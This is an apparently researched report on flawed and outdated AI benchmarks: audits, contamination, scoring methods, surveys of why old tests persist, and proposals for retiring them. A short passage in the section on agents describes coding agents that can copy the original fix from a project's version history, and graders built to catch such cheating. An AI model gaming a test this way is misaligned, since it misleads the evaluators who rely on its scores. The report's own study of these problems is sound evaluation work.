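Epoch AI upgraded its software for running SWE-bench Verified in the same month as the first audit. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its page still gives the older estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty.

### Faults that came with agents

Most of the faults these audits found don't depend on how people use models. A wrong answer in MMLU's key makes the score misleading whether a base model, a chat model or a person takes the test. A coding test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention would be just as unfair to a chat model that wrote the whole fix in one reply. OpenAI attributes the faults in the coding tasks to their source material. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues, often during long discussions, so the description, code and tests don't always match outside that setting. Contamination doesn't depend on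 the interface either, because it happens in training.

Copying from the version history depends on how the model is used. Some early systems on SWE-bench searched the project for relevant files and passed them to a model, which then wrote a fix. A model used this way sees only the text it receives. An agent that can run commands can also open the project's history and find the answer there, even though the problem and its tests haven't changed.

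Evaluators can keep the test items unchanged and still stop models from looking up the fixes. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hid the version history and blocked code-hosting sites when it ran SWE-bench Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI takes similar precautions with SWE-bench Verified. These precautions don't help with unfair tests or with fixes that a model memorised in training.

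Agents have also widened the gap between the test and ordinary use. SWE-bench gives an agent one description and one attempt, with no chance to ask what the maintainers want. In ordinary use, a programmer can answer the agent's questions and send the work back for changes. METR stresses that the agents it tested couldn't respond to the maintainers' objections, so its results don't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

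Newer benchmarks are designed to measure more closely what maintainers want. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that DeepSWE was in the index only from June to October 2026. Its replacement, FrontierCode, grades changes to real projects on whether a maintainer would merge them. In the current version, the problems are private and agents can use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original fix. Language models now do part of the grading and help decide whether an agent cheated, so an audit would have to check their judgments as well as the tests.

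## Surveys and interviews on why outdated tests are still reported

In February 2026 OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it. In June, Anthropic still included the benchmark in the system card for its newest models. Publishing a benchmark's faults is evidently not enough to end its use. Researchers have suggested several reasons why people keep using old tests, but only some of these would justify doing so.

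### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned. Twenty-seven releases mentioned none, and the other 112 highlighted 231 different benchmarks in total. Because the study covers press releases and company blogs but not model cards, it shows what developers chose to advertise, not everything they measured.

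Most benchmarks in these announcements did not recur across developers, which suggests that familiar old tests did not dominate. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Most were also recent, with 71.9% from the last three years and 28.1% from 2025 alone.

These percentages count each benchmark once, however often developers used it. A test that one company mentioned once weighs as much as AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. To rank benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues used

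$$\sqrt{N_{\text{builders}} \cdot N_{\text{highlights}}}$$

where the two numbers are how many developers and how many releases highlighted the test. A benchmark that one company put in 30 releases scores about 5.5, while one that six companies put in nine releases scores about 7.3. This keeps a company that releases many models from deciding the ranking. The table gives the ranks of some well-known tests among all releases and by type of model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developers of fully open models usually publish the training data and code as well.

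| Benchmark | All releases | Closed models | Open-weight models | Fully open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 4 | 7 | – |
| MMLU | 10 | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 11 | 24 | 11 | 2 |

Old tests are a small share of all the benchmarks reported in announcements, but a larger share of those that many announcements report. MMLU, from 2020, and MATH, from 2021, are still among the 15 most popular benchmarks. So is MMMLU, a translation of MMLU's questions into other languages.

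MMLU ranks 35th among closed models, sixth among open-weight models and first among fully open ones, though the last rank is based on only ten releases. One likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models often publish the base model too. Baack and colleagues included base models that the announcements mentioned, and MMLU suits those models better than commercial chat products. Another likely reason is that many open models are small and still have room to improve on MMLU. The ranks don't show how much each reason contributes.

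During 2025 the announcements gave less space to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more to agent tasks. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the collection came out that year. Developers replaced tests quickly but rarely agreed on the replacements.

### Launch pages and system cards in 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading companies' launch pages focused on much newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, opens with Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. New tests can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" three of the benchmarks on the page, including ARC-AGI-3, which was six months old. A company can promote a near-perfect score once, but its next model has almost no room to improve on it.

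OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, groups its claims by type of work, such as professional documents, web design and coding. The tests in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also each cover a type of work. Agents' Last Exam consists of multistep professional tasks, and Harvey LAB-AA consists of legal assignments. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with work the models did before release, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rather than with scores.

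A company can lead with new tests and still list old ones further down, so these openings alone don't show that it has dropped any. The evidence that companies have dropped MMLU is stronger, because OpenAI didn't report a score on it for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic didn't report one for Claude Opus 5.

System cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's testing and safety, differ by company. The capability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the areas that OpenAI tracks for severe risks. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covers general benchmarks. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a difference of two or three problems out of 500. Both scores are far above 83.6%, the ceiling that OpenAI's audit suggested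 for a model that had never seen the fixes.

GPQA Diamond also remained in use in summer 2026. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran it on Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards make it refuse some scientific questions. Anthropic offers a setting that passes refused requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with this setting on, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, a difference of about 75 of the 198 questions.

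The higher score shows what a customer gets from two models together, and the lower one shows what Fable 5 will answer by itself. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows, as readers normally assume a GPQA score does. The questions haven't changed since 2023, but the product now includes a filter and a second model, which the test's designers didn't plan for.

### Old defaults in an October 2026 paper

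Academic papers change their tests more slowly than launch pages do. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can improve by training on questions it writes itself. Most of their experiments used two small chat models from Google's Gemma 4 family. They measured progress on MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and checked for side effects on older tests such as ARC-Challenge and Winogrande.

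On the multiple-choice tests, when the model wrote out its reasoning first, they took the answer from the last line of its response. Otherwise, they adapted the prompts to Gemma's chat template and scored log-likelihoods, following the defaults of EleutherAI's harness. They reported MMLU scores from before and after self-training.

| Model | Log-likelihood, no reasoning | Written answer after reasoning |
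|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B (chat model) | 37.5% → 47.7% | 69.9% → 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (chat model) | 54.3% → 61.9% | 76.0% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (base model) | 72.0% → 75.1% | – |

Before the training, the smaller Gemma model scored 32 points lower under log-likelihood scoring. Some of that gap is the benefit of reasoning, and some may come from reading a chat model's answer in the wrong place. Sick and colleagues did not score written answers without reasoning, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Using letter probabilities with a chat template is suspect because it gave Qwen3-14B a score below chance in Verma's experiments.

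The choice of method also affects the paper's main claim. Its introduction reports a 10.2-point improvement on MMLU, but the same model gained only 1.2 points when it could reason. Sick and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the higher starting score, which left less room for improvement. Their explanation is plausible, and on GPQA the smaller model gained more with reasoning than without it.

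Practice with the format may account for part of the 10.2-point gain. Most of the training questions the models wrote had four lettered options, like MMLU's. Training on topics from HellaSwag and GSM8K, with no MMLU topics, still raised the MMLU score by 5.1 points. Sick and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain is general, but a model more used to lettered options could show the same rise. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated questions added only 0.8 points, so practice with the format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Written answers without reasoning would have helped to settle this.

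The last row of the table shows that comparing scores across types of model can be misleading. Qwen's base model is almost 18 points ahead of the larger Gemma chat model by log-likelihood, but four points behind once the Gemma model can reason and write its answer. The models come from different companies, so the scoring method can't explain all of the first gap, but a reader who saw only the left-hand column would probably misjudge which model is more useful.

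### What people who use benchmarks say

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewers asked how participants chose benchmarks and what decisions depended on the scores, then sorted 521 passages from the transcripts by theme.

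The participants came from professional networks, social media posts and recommendations by other participants, and 16 of them were men. A sample like this can show why people use a benchmark but not how common each reason is. The interviews took place in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so they provide little evidence about agents.

People in all three fields used benchmarks to compare models. A poor score could stop a project, but a good one was rarely enough to approve a product. In research, however, a better score counted as success in itself. One team leader said that if a paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published".

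A PhD student said that anyone evaluating language models would use MMLU and two other popular tests "because everyone uses them". A software developer who had read through MMLU's questions called them awful and said many were irrelevant or wrong. Hardy and colleagues use a theory of technology adoption to explain how a test can remain popular despite such opinions. According to the theory, adoption depends on whether a tool seems useful and is easy to use, whether colleagues expect it, and whether the supporting equipment exists. For people in product and policy work, public benchmarks generally met every condition except usefulness.

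Popularity was a modest theme in the transcripts. Six passages described choosing a benchmark because it was widely used, and three because the speaker had used it before, while 18 described wanting a standard way to compare two models. No passage described running a benchmark only because it was popular. One participant could account for several passages, but the counts suggest that most participants wanted information from the tests and that popularity mainly influenced which test they picked.

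### Comparing new models with old ones

Wanting a standard comparison is a valid reason to keep an old test. A developer that moves to a new benchmark every few months can't show how much its models have improved over two years unless it retests the old ones, some of which may no longer be available.

This justification depends on keeping the test conditions the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that so many choices go into a result that any two scores are hard to compare. An evaluator who runs every model in the same setup can make good use of an old test, but scores copied from different announcements are much weaker evidence.

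A benchmark also becomes less useful to the companies still reporting it each time another company stops. R&D World's table has no SWE-bench Verified score from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, so readers could compare Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 with those for its earlier models, but not with GPT-5.5's.

Developers' behaviour suggests that comparability is not their main concern, since they often highlight different tests from their competitors. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted, 63.2% each appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even shared tests can be hard to recognise because developers label them differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

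Comparability doesn't help when a benchmark's scores no longer mean what they did. For example, if one model learned the fixes in SWE-bench Verified during training and an earlier one did not, running both under identical conditions doesn't show which is better at fixing new bugs.

### Harnesses and the cost of change

Running an old test takes little effort because the standard harnesses already include it and other researchers will recognise the settings. Only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results, according to a study that Eriksson and colleagues cite. Anyone adopting one of the others has to write some of the code needed to reproduce results and defend the choices in it.

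Using the defaults also has a scientific advantage because other people can repeat the experiment. That justifies documenting and sharing a setup, but it doesn't make the setup suitable for a new type of model. Sick and colleagues could have kept the default scores and added written answers without reasoning to show readers how much the results depended on the method.

Building a new benchmark takes far more work than running an old one, and the people who do it often get little credit. One interviewed researcher described colleagues who assume the job is only collecting some data and ask, "How hard can it be?" Another said that conferences tend to reject papers that offer a new benchmark without a new method. He saw "no ROI on that for a PhD student", meaning that the work wouldn't be worth the time.

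This helps explain why academics keep using old tests, but it is a poor explanation for why large companies do. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' collection came out in 2025. Model developers fully or partly created 36 of the 231, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. There are too few new tests that several developers accept and that someone has checked carefully.

### Reviewers, customers and reputation

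The team leader's remark about publication is fairly direct evidence of pressure from reviewers. Reviewers demand a comparison with earlier methods, but it doesn't have to be on an old test. Authors use the old one because earlier papers include scores on it. If they chose a new benchmark, they would have to rerun the competing methods themselves, and a reviewer might suspect them of picking a test that favoured their own method.

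There is less evidence of pressure from customers. Four of Hardy and colleagues' interview passages described running a benchmark because a customer had asked for it, with no other information to gain, and two described choosing one to meet a customer's needs. Several people who worked on products thought public benchmarks had little to do with what their customers wanted, and a venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Customers may still ask for familiar scores when they buy a model, but a handful of interview remarks can't show how often.

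Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and they describe how a test can become a standard almost by accident. If researchers introduce a benchmark together with a model that becomes popular, later papers cite both, even if nobody meant the benchmark to be a general measure. A standard test picture in image processing was an even more arbitrary choice. According to the most credible account, researchers needed an image just as someone walked in with the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, and they used its centrefold.

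GPQA Diamond's history is similar, though less arbitrary. It was created to provide hard questions for experiments on how people could supervise an AI whose answers they can't easily check. Announcements of closed models came to highlight it more than any other benchmark, usually as a measure of knowledge or reasoning.

The review also reports that it is hard for new benchmarks to displace well-cited ones. This is compatible with the many new tests in the 2025 announcements, since a new test can easily appear in one announcement and never in others. Eriksson and colleagues collected only works that mainly criticise benchmarks, so their review is a better guide to the possible reasons old benchmarks persist than to the benefits of a stable standard.

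Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism doesn't seem to affect a benchmark's popularity much, and give Humanity's Last Exam as an example. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after that report.

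Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam despite the criticism, but the criticism may still have had some effect. The test was new that year, so mentions would probably have risen anyway as more companies adopted it, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the report. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only about 18% of the questions. If 29% of those are faulty, they account for roughly 5% of the whole test, slightly less than the estimated error rate in MMLU. A developer could reasonably accept that error rate as long as the best scores were far below 95%.

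None of these studies tested whether people defend a benchmark because their own reputations depend on it, which would be harder to show. When OpenAI criticised SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's co-creator Ofir Press agreed that the best models had saturated it, which one would not expect from someone who put their reputation first.

### Favourable scores

Companies benefit from reporting tests on which they do well. Eriksson and colleagues found that many researchers describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, and Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use them to tell a story of progress. In 2025, none of the 231 highlighted benchmarks was about bias or safety. Companies usually put bias and safety results in model cards, which fewer people read.

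This interest doesn't always favour old tests. A company whose model scores 99% on a saturated benchmark can't use it to show a lead over a rival with 98.5%, so it has a reason to find a test with a wider gap. In November, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, and noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Marketing therefore better explains why the leading companies change benchmarks so quickly than why anyone still reports MMLU.

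The same interest can lead a smaller developer to report an old test. A new open model may look respectable on MMLU, where the best models' lead stopped growing long ago, but very weak on a test for agents. This could explain MMLU's high rank among open models, but it could be explained equally well by developers reporting MMLU for their base models, which is a much better reason to report it.

### Base models and small training runs

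Old tests are easiest to justify during the first stage of training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Developers at this stage have to choose between sources of text or ways of mixing them, and a full-size run is too expensive to repeat for every option. They can instead train a small model on each candidate and compare the results, but they need a test that works on small base models.

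Chat-style tests usually can't compare small base models, because these models follow instructions too poorly to score on them. Training each model to chat first would add expense and make the comparison less reliable, since one model might score higher only because it responded better to the chat training.

Log-likelihood scoring avoids both problems and can detect progress long before a model writes correct answers. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long, and one small model gives each token a probability of 0.3 while another gives each 0.4. Their chances of writing the whole answer correctly are $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, and $0.4^5$, or 1.0%. On a 500-question test, the first model would get about one question right and the second about five, a difference that could easily be luck. But the second model gives the full answer more than four times the probability that the first does, and a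 harness that uses the probabilities can measure this difference on all 500 questions.

Results from real models also support the case. Biderman and colleagues' comparison of formats suggests that a chat-style test would have hidden most of GPT-NeoX-20B's knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base, a stronger model, scored 72.0% on MMLU by log-likelihood without any training in conversation. Sick and colleagues also point out that improvements measured this way can't come from easier answer extraction, because the harness doesn't extract answers.

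Developers of base models have reasons other than cost and habit to use old tests. The tests measure what these developers want to know, through the interface that the models were built for. Developers can always read the probabilities of their own base models, so the restrictions on reading commercial models' probabilities don't matter. Saturation is also less of a problem, because a test that is too easy for the best chat models can still be hard for a model with a billion parameters.

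That defence covers some old tests better than others. HellaSwag's format suits base models well, but its badly written wrong endings can give the answer away. A dataset that makes a small model better at spotting clumsy sentences could then appear to improve its knowledge of the world. MMLU's lettered format can instead hide knowledge, since a very small model may know some of the answers and still score at chance.

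A good result on a small base model is also useful only if it predicts that a large model will perform well after chat and reasoning training. None of the studies described here tested whether it does. Whoever announces the finished product therefore can't rely on the scores that guided the choice of data, and has to test the product again through the interface customers will use.

Contamination is particularly dangerous when developers use old tests to choose training data. MMLU's questions have been on the web since 2020, so one candidate dataset may contain more copies of them than another. The small model trained on that dataset will score higher, and the developer may pick the dataset for the full-size run because it contained the answers. Searching both datasets for the test questions before comparing the scores would catch word-for-word copies, but not paraphrases or translations.

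## Criteria and procedures for retiring a benchmark

MMLU can still help a developer choose training data for a small base model, although it is nearly useless for comparing the best commercial chat models. Anyone who retires a benchmark therefore has to decide which uses should end. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes criteria and a procedure for these decisions. It defines deprecation, or retirement, as avoiding a benchmark when evaluating current and future models. Old scores stay on the record, and researchers can still get permission to study the test.

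### Seven reasons to retire a test

The table lists the paper's seven criteria. The 95% figure and the moderation example are invented illustrations.

| Criterion | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the ceiling that further gains reveal little | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items, so their scores don't show how they handle new ones | Test questions that leaked into training data |
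| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers let a model score well without the ability | If 95% of the cases in an anomaly test are normal, a model that never reports an anomaly scores 95% |
| High annotation error rate | Too many labels or reference answers are wrong | MMLU's virology questions |
| Task obsolescence | Models have solved the task, or it no longer matters | Unscrambling letters into words, which counts as much as causal reasoning in the BIG-bench collection |
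| Invalidated assumptions | The test relies on a simplification that no longer fits the way people use models | Finding one fact in a long text, when real work requires several |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels changes over time | A word that a moderation test labels harmless becomes an insult |

San Joaquin and colleagues call the list incomplete and compare it to case law, which grows as precedents accumulate. They set no thresholds, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same test. A single threshold for errors would make little sense, because the same error rate matters more as scores rise. An assessor would learn more by comparing the test's error rate with the gap between the best score and 100%.

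### Where a change of interface fits

A change of interface has no separate entry in the list and fits best under invalidated assumptions. The paper's example of that criterion is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find a single fact hidden in a long, unrelated text. People often use models with software that fetches documents, and the model then has to combine several facts and reason about them. A model could pass the needle test and still be bad at this.

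The needle test has also become too easy. Models were very bad at it in 2023 and had come close to solving it by 2025, according to Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide by the company's evaluation team. The two faults call for different replacements. If saturation were the only problem, a longer text might be enough. The outdated assumption calls for a test with several linked facts, such as RULER, which includes tasks where models follow a chain of variables to reach a value. (Models have nearly solved that one too.)

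First-token scoring depends on a model giving its answer first. Closed-book knowledge tests assume that the model can't look anything up, which is partly why Hugging Face's guide predicts that evaluators will slowly phase them out. Their case also resembles task obsolescence, since recall matters less to someone whose model can search.

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the maintainers keep the valid parts and release a new version. Partial retirement may be enough for contamination or statistical bias, because maintainers can remove leaked items or rebalance the answers. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are. Full retirement is typically appropriate when a benchmark's assumptions no longer hold.

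That last recommendation suits the needle test, since every item contains the outdated assumption. It is too severe when only the scoring rule contains the assumption. MMLU's questions can be scored without reading the first token, so an evaluator can keep them and let chat models write their answers. HellaSwag is harder to adapt, since listing its endings in the prompt may turn it into a different test.

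### Assessment, reporting and notification

The procedure has three phases. During assessment, the people responsible for a benchmark regularly check how close scores are to the ceiling, read published criticism and ask users for feedback. If they decide to retire it, they write a report that gives the reasons, the affected version, a timeline, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret past results. They then notify users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and should contact important users directly. Catalogues should clearly mark the benchmark as retired, much as journals mark retracted papers.

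A benchmark's developers know it best, but they may have abandoned it or may want to protect their earlier work. San Joaquin and colleagues would also let outside bodies, such as government agencies and industry groups, retire a test. Developers could appeal, and independent experts would review the decisions. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a safety institute urgently retires a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and tells the developers only afterwards. The developers appeal and submit an improved version, and the institute then directs users to the new version.

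The paper includes a sample report that describes real faults in the original SWE-bench and announces its fictional retirement, effective November 2025. The report recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. In February 2026, OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified in favour of SWE-bench Pro, and in July 2026 it rejected SWE-bench Pro too. A retirement report that names a replacement should therefore include a date for checking whether the replacement is still sound.

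### A proposed role for the EU AI Office

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, keep lists of retired benchmarks. The Office would start with tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons. Its staff would look at the scores in model cards, weigh research on contamination, test models directly or consult experts. They would then publish a report and notify national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards by the Office's deadline.

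The paper bases this role on two parts of the AI Act, one about evaluating high-risk AI and the other about supplementing the benchmarks that help classify models as systemic risks. It treats lists of retired tests as an example of both tasks. The researchers therefore infer the power to retire a benchmark from more general duties.

The paper's most forceful recommendation is to discourage the use of retired benchmarks through compliance rules, possibly by keeping models off the market if their developers tested them on one. Such a rule, if applied by benchmark name, could punish a company for reporting an extra score or for using MMLU sensibly during training. It would also conflict with the paper's advice that each list apply to a specific context. A narrower rule would let developers run any test but forbid them from citing a retired one to support a safety claim.

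### Planning for retirement in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide, while designing a test, how they will revise, expand or retire it once the best models' scores become statistically indistinguishable. The main advantage of deciding this early is that nobody yet knows which company retiring the test would help.

However, an automatic rule could easily retire a benchmark too early. It might have retired ARC-AGI-1, for example, before reasoning models made the test useful again. Someone designing a test in 2020 also could not have written a sensible rule for agents. Both problems are smaller if the rule triggers a review instead of retirement, and if a major change in how people use models also triggers a review.

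In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) divide a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They derived 46 criteria for the first four stages from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They wrote no criteria for retirement because they were assessing benchmarks still in use, but they ask developers who stop maintaining a benchmark to say so in its official materials.

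Several of the 46 criteria would make it easier to decide later whether to retire a benchmark. The documentation should give the highest and lowest possible scores, as well as the scores of people and of random guessing, because saturation is hard to judge without them. Another criterion is that the code should work both with models run on the tester's own computer and with models available only through a company's API. A test that needs token probabilities doesn't meet this criterion if the company withholds them.

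Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion and regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good. MMLU had the lowest weighted average, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. A low score is a reason to look closely at a benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether to retire it. All the criteria count equally, so MMLU's maintainers could raise its score by naming a contact person and adding comments to the code, without correcting any questions. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the assessment this way, and say it can't establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

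### MMLU for three purposes

Four of the seven criteria matter most for MMLU, and their importance depends on what the score is for.

| Criterion | Comparing the best chat models | Checking a base model during training | Supporting a claim to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Severe | Usually not a problem for small models | Severe for the newest models |
| Contamination | Likely | Developers can search their own training data | Likely, and hard for outsiders to check |
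| Annotation errors | Large compared with the gaps between models | Tolerable, and partly correctable | Severe in some subjects |
| Invalidated assumptions | Depends on how the tester reads answers | Few, since the method suits base models | Knowledge questions don't show what a model can do with tools |
| Decision | Full retirement | Keep a corrected version | Full retirement, except for checking old claims |

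Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) described MMLU as saturated above 91%. If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, as Gema and colleagues estimated, a model that answers every sound question correctly and gets no credit for the others scores about 93.5%. The best models can then differ by only about 2.5 points. Correcting the answer key would widen that range by a few points, but the questions have been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them. A poor MMLU score might still show that something is wrong with a new chat model, provided that the scorer reads its answers correctly.

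Developers who test base models can use more definite criteria. *Panorama of LM evaluations* (Fourrier, 2025) presents four from Guilherme Penedo of Hugging Face's FineWeb team, which works on training data. Scores should rise as training continues and be clearly better than chance. Differences between models should be larger than the noise between runs, and the models should keep roughly the same ranking from one checkpoint to the next.

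A developer can measure all four, and MMLU may fail the third early in training. Hugging Face's guide explains that models learn to handle lettered options only after a lot of training, so it recommends the cloze format for small experiments and lettered options for the main run. It also warns that using a test to choose training methods biases the finished model's score on that test. A developer could therefore keep MMLU for internal decisions and leave it out of the launch announcement.

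The regulatory case is the most serious. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model knows little about viruses and cites a score of 57% on MMLU's virology questions. The audit by Gema and colleagues showed that a leading model can score that low mainly because of faulty questions, so the regulator would be treating errors in the test as evidence of safety. A high score wouldn't show that the model is dangerous either, because a model that passes a virology exam may still be unable to help anyone do dangerous laboratory work.

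Reuel and colleagues point out that Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation software, includes both MMLU and GPQA despite their difference in quality, and they worry that governments will rely on the results. Including a flawed test is harmless if officials know its faults. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a policy brief on the study, recommends that policymakers encourage everyone who relies on an evaluation to describe the benchmark's quality. In the virology example, that would have meant disclosing the error rate next to the score.

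### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024 and later retired the leaderboard itself. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for replacing the tests, all of which are on San Joaquin and colleagues' list. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and the ARC science questions. Some developers had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA in their training data. MMLU and GSM8K also contained errors.

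The GSM8K error was a format mismatch. The harness treated a colon as the end of the answer, which lowered the scores of models that wrote long explanations. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but did fairly well on harder problems from MATH.

The new version used MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the hardest MATH problems, BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MuSR, which contains long puzzles such as murder mysteries. The maintainers also worked with EleutherAI to add chat templates to the harness. But the leaderboard still ranked base and chat models together, so any choice of interface could favour one type. Hugging Face acknowledged that IFEval's format favoured chat models. On GPQA, Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 as a base model and 4.92 as a chat model, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Hugging Face wondered whether chat training had damaged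 the model's knowledge, but a format that suited the base model better could produce the same gap.

In February 2025 Hugging Face had to correct the new version as well. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the scorer had rejected correct answers to the MATH problems because of their formatting. After Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models, the average on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The repair worked because the questions were sound and only the scoring rule was wrong.

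The leaderboard closed the next month. In a post on the company's site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead", without explaining why. Other statements from that spring suggest possible reasons. Fourrier, who presented the leaderboard in slides for Hugging Face, wrote that tests are interesting only if they are hard and that rankings hold only while everyone plays fair. Fortune reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, said saturated tests made it hard to tell which model was best. Wolf suggested testing how well models act on their own and perform in specific uses.

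As replacements, burtenshaw recommended four community leaderboards, which cover chat models, models that process images, agents, and reward models (models that score other models' outputs during training). None of them is for base language models, although Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* recommends the Open LLM Leaderboard for finding the best base model and another ranking for chat models. The closure therefore left no direct replacement for comparing base models, the use for which old tests are easiest to defend. In the comments, a user who trained models complained that independent developers no longer had an official leaderboard for comparing their work.

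In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which lets the owner of a benchmark dataset host its leaderboard. The system collects scores from model pages and keeps a history of changes, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Anyone can submit results, and a badge marks those that can be reproduced. This spreads the work, but it means no central team decides when a test is out of date.

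### Kensho and Epoch AI

Kensho, an AI company owned by the financial-data firm S&P Global, gave clearer reasons for closing its finance leaderboard in July 2025. According to Kensho's *The Future of S&P AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4 Turbo led its test of financial fundamentals with 88% in April 2024. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to pass 91%, and by March 2025 six models had scored between 90% and 92.5%. Kensho concluded that the benchmark was saturated.

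The shift to reasoning models contributed to this closure because they did well on the test, which was still valid for them. Kensho didn't report checking whether the questions that models still missed were faulty or just hard, so scores may have levelled off below the highest achievable score. It released the test data, which lets outsiders check, but offered no direct replacement. Developers can now train on the questions, which makes the closure harder to reverse.

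Epoch AI kept SWE-bench Verified on its site but labelled it "Flawed", although in 2025 it had described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low". It updated its software for the test again in March 2026, after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A label lets the record of scores continue and warns casual readers, but the benchmark's page doesn't explain it. Readers can't tell whether to distrust the scores, the ranking or both, and San Joaquin and colleagues want a retirement report to give that kind of guidance.

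### Linking old scores to new ones

When a new benchmark replaces an old one, the scores are on different scales. Even averages over several tests can be hard to compare, because they depend on how the evaluator treats guessing. Hugging Face's second leaderboard rescaled each score so that random guessing earned zero. Suppose one model scores 0% on a test with written answers and 52% on a test with two options per question, while another scores 10% and 40%. The first model has the higher raw average, 26% against 25%. After rescaling, its 52% becomes 4% and the other model's 40% becomes zero, so the second model has the higher average, 5% against 2%.

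Epoch AI developed a more general method, with funding from Google DeepMind and in collaboration with its researchers, and uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, for its difficulty and for how quickly scores on it rise. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

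where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a multiple-choice test the curve has to start at the chance level instead of zero.

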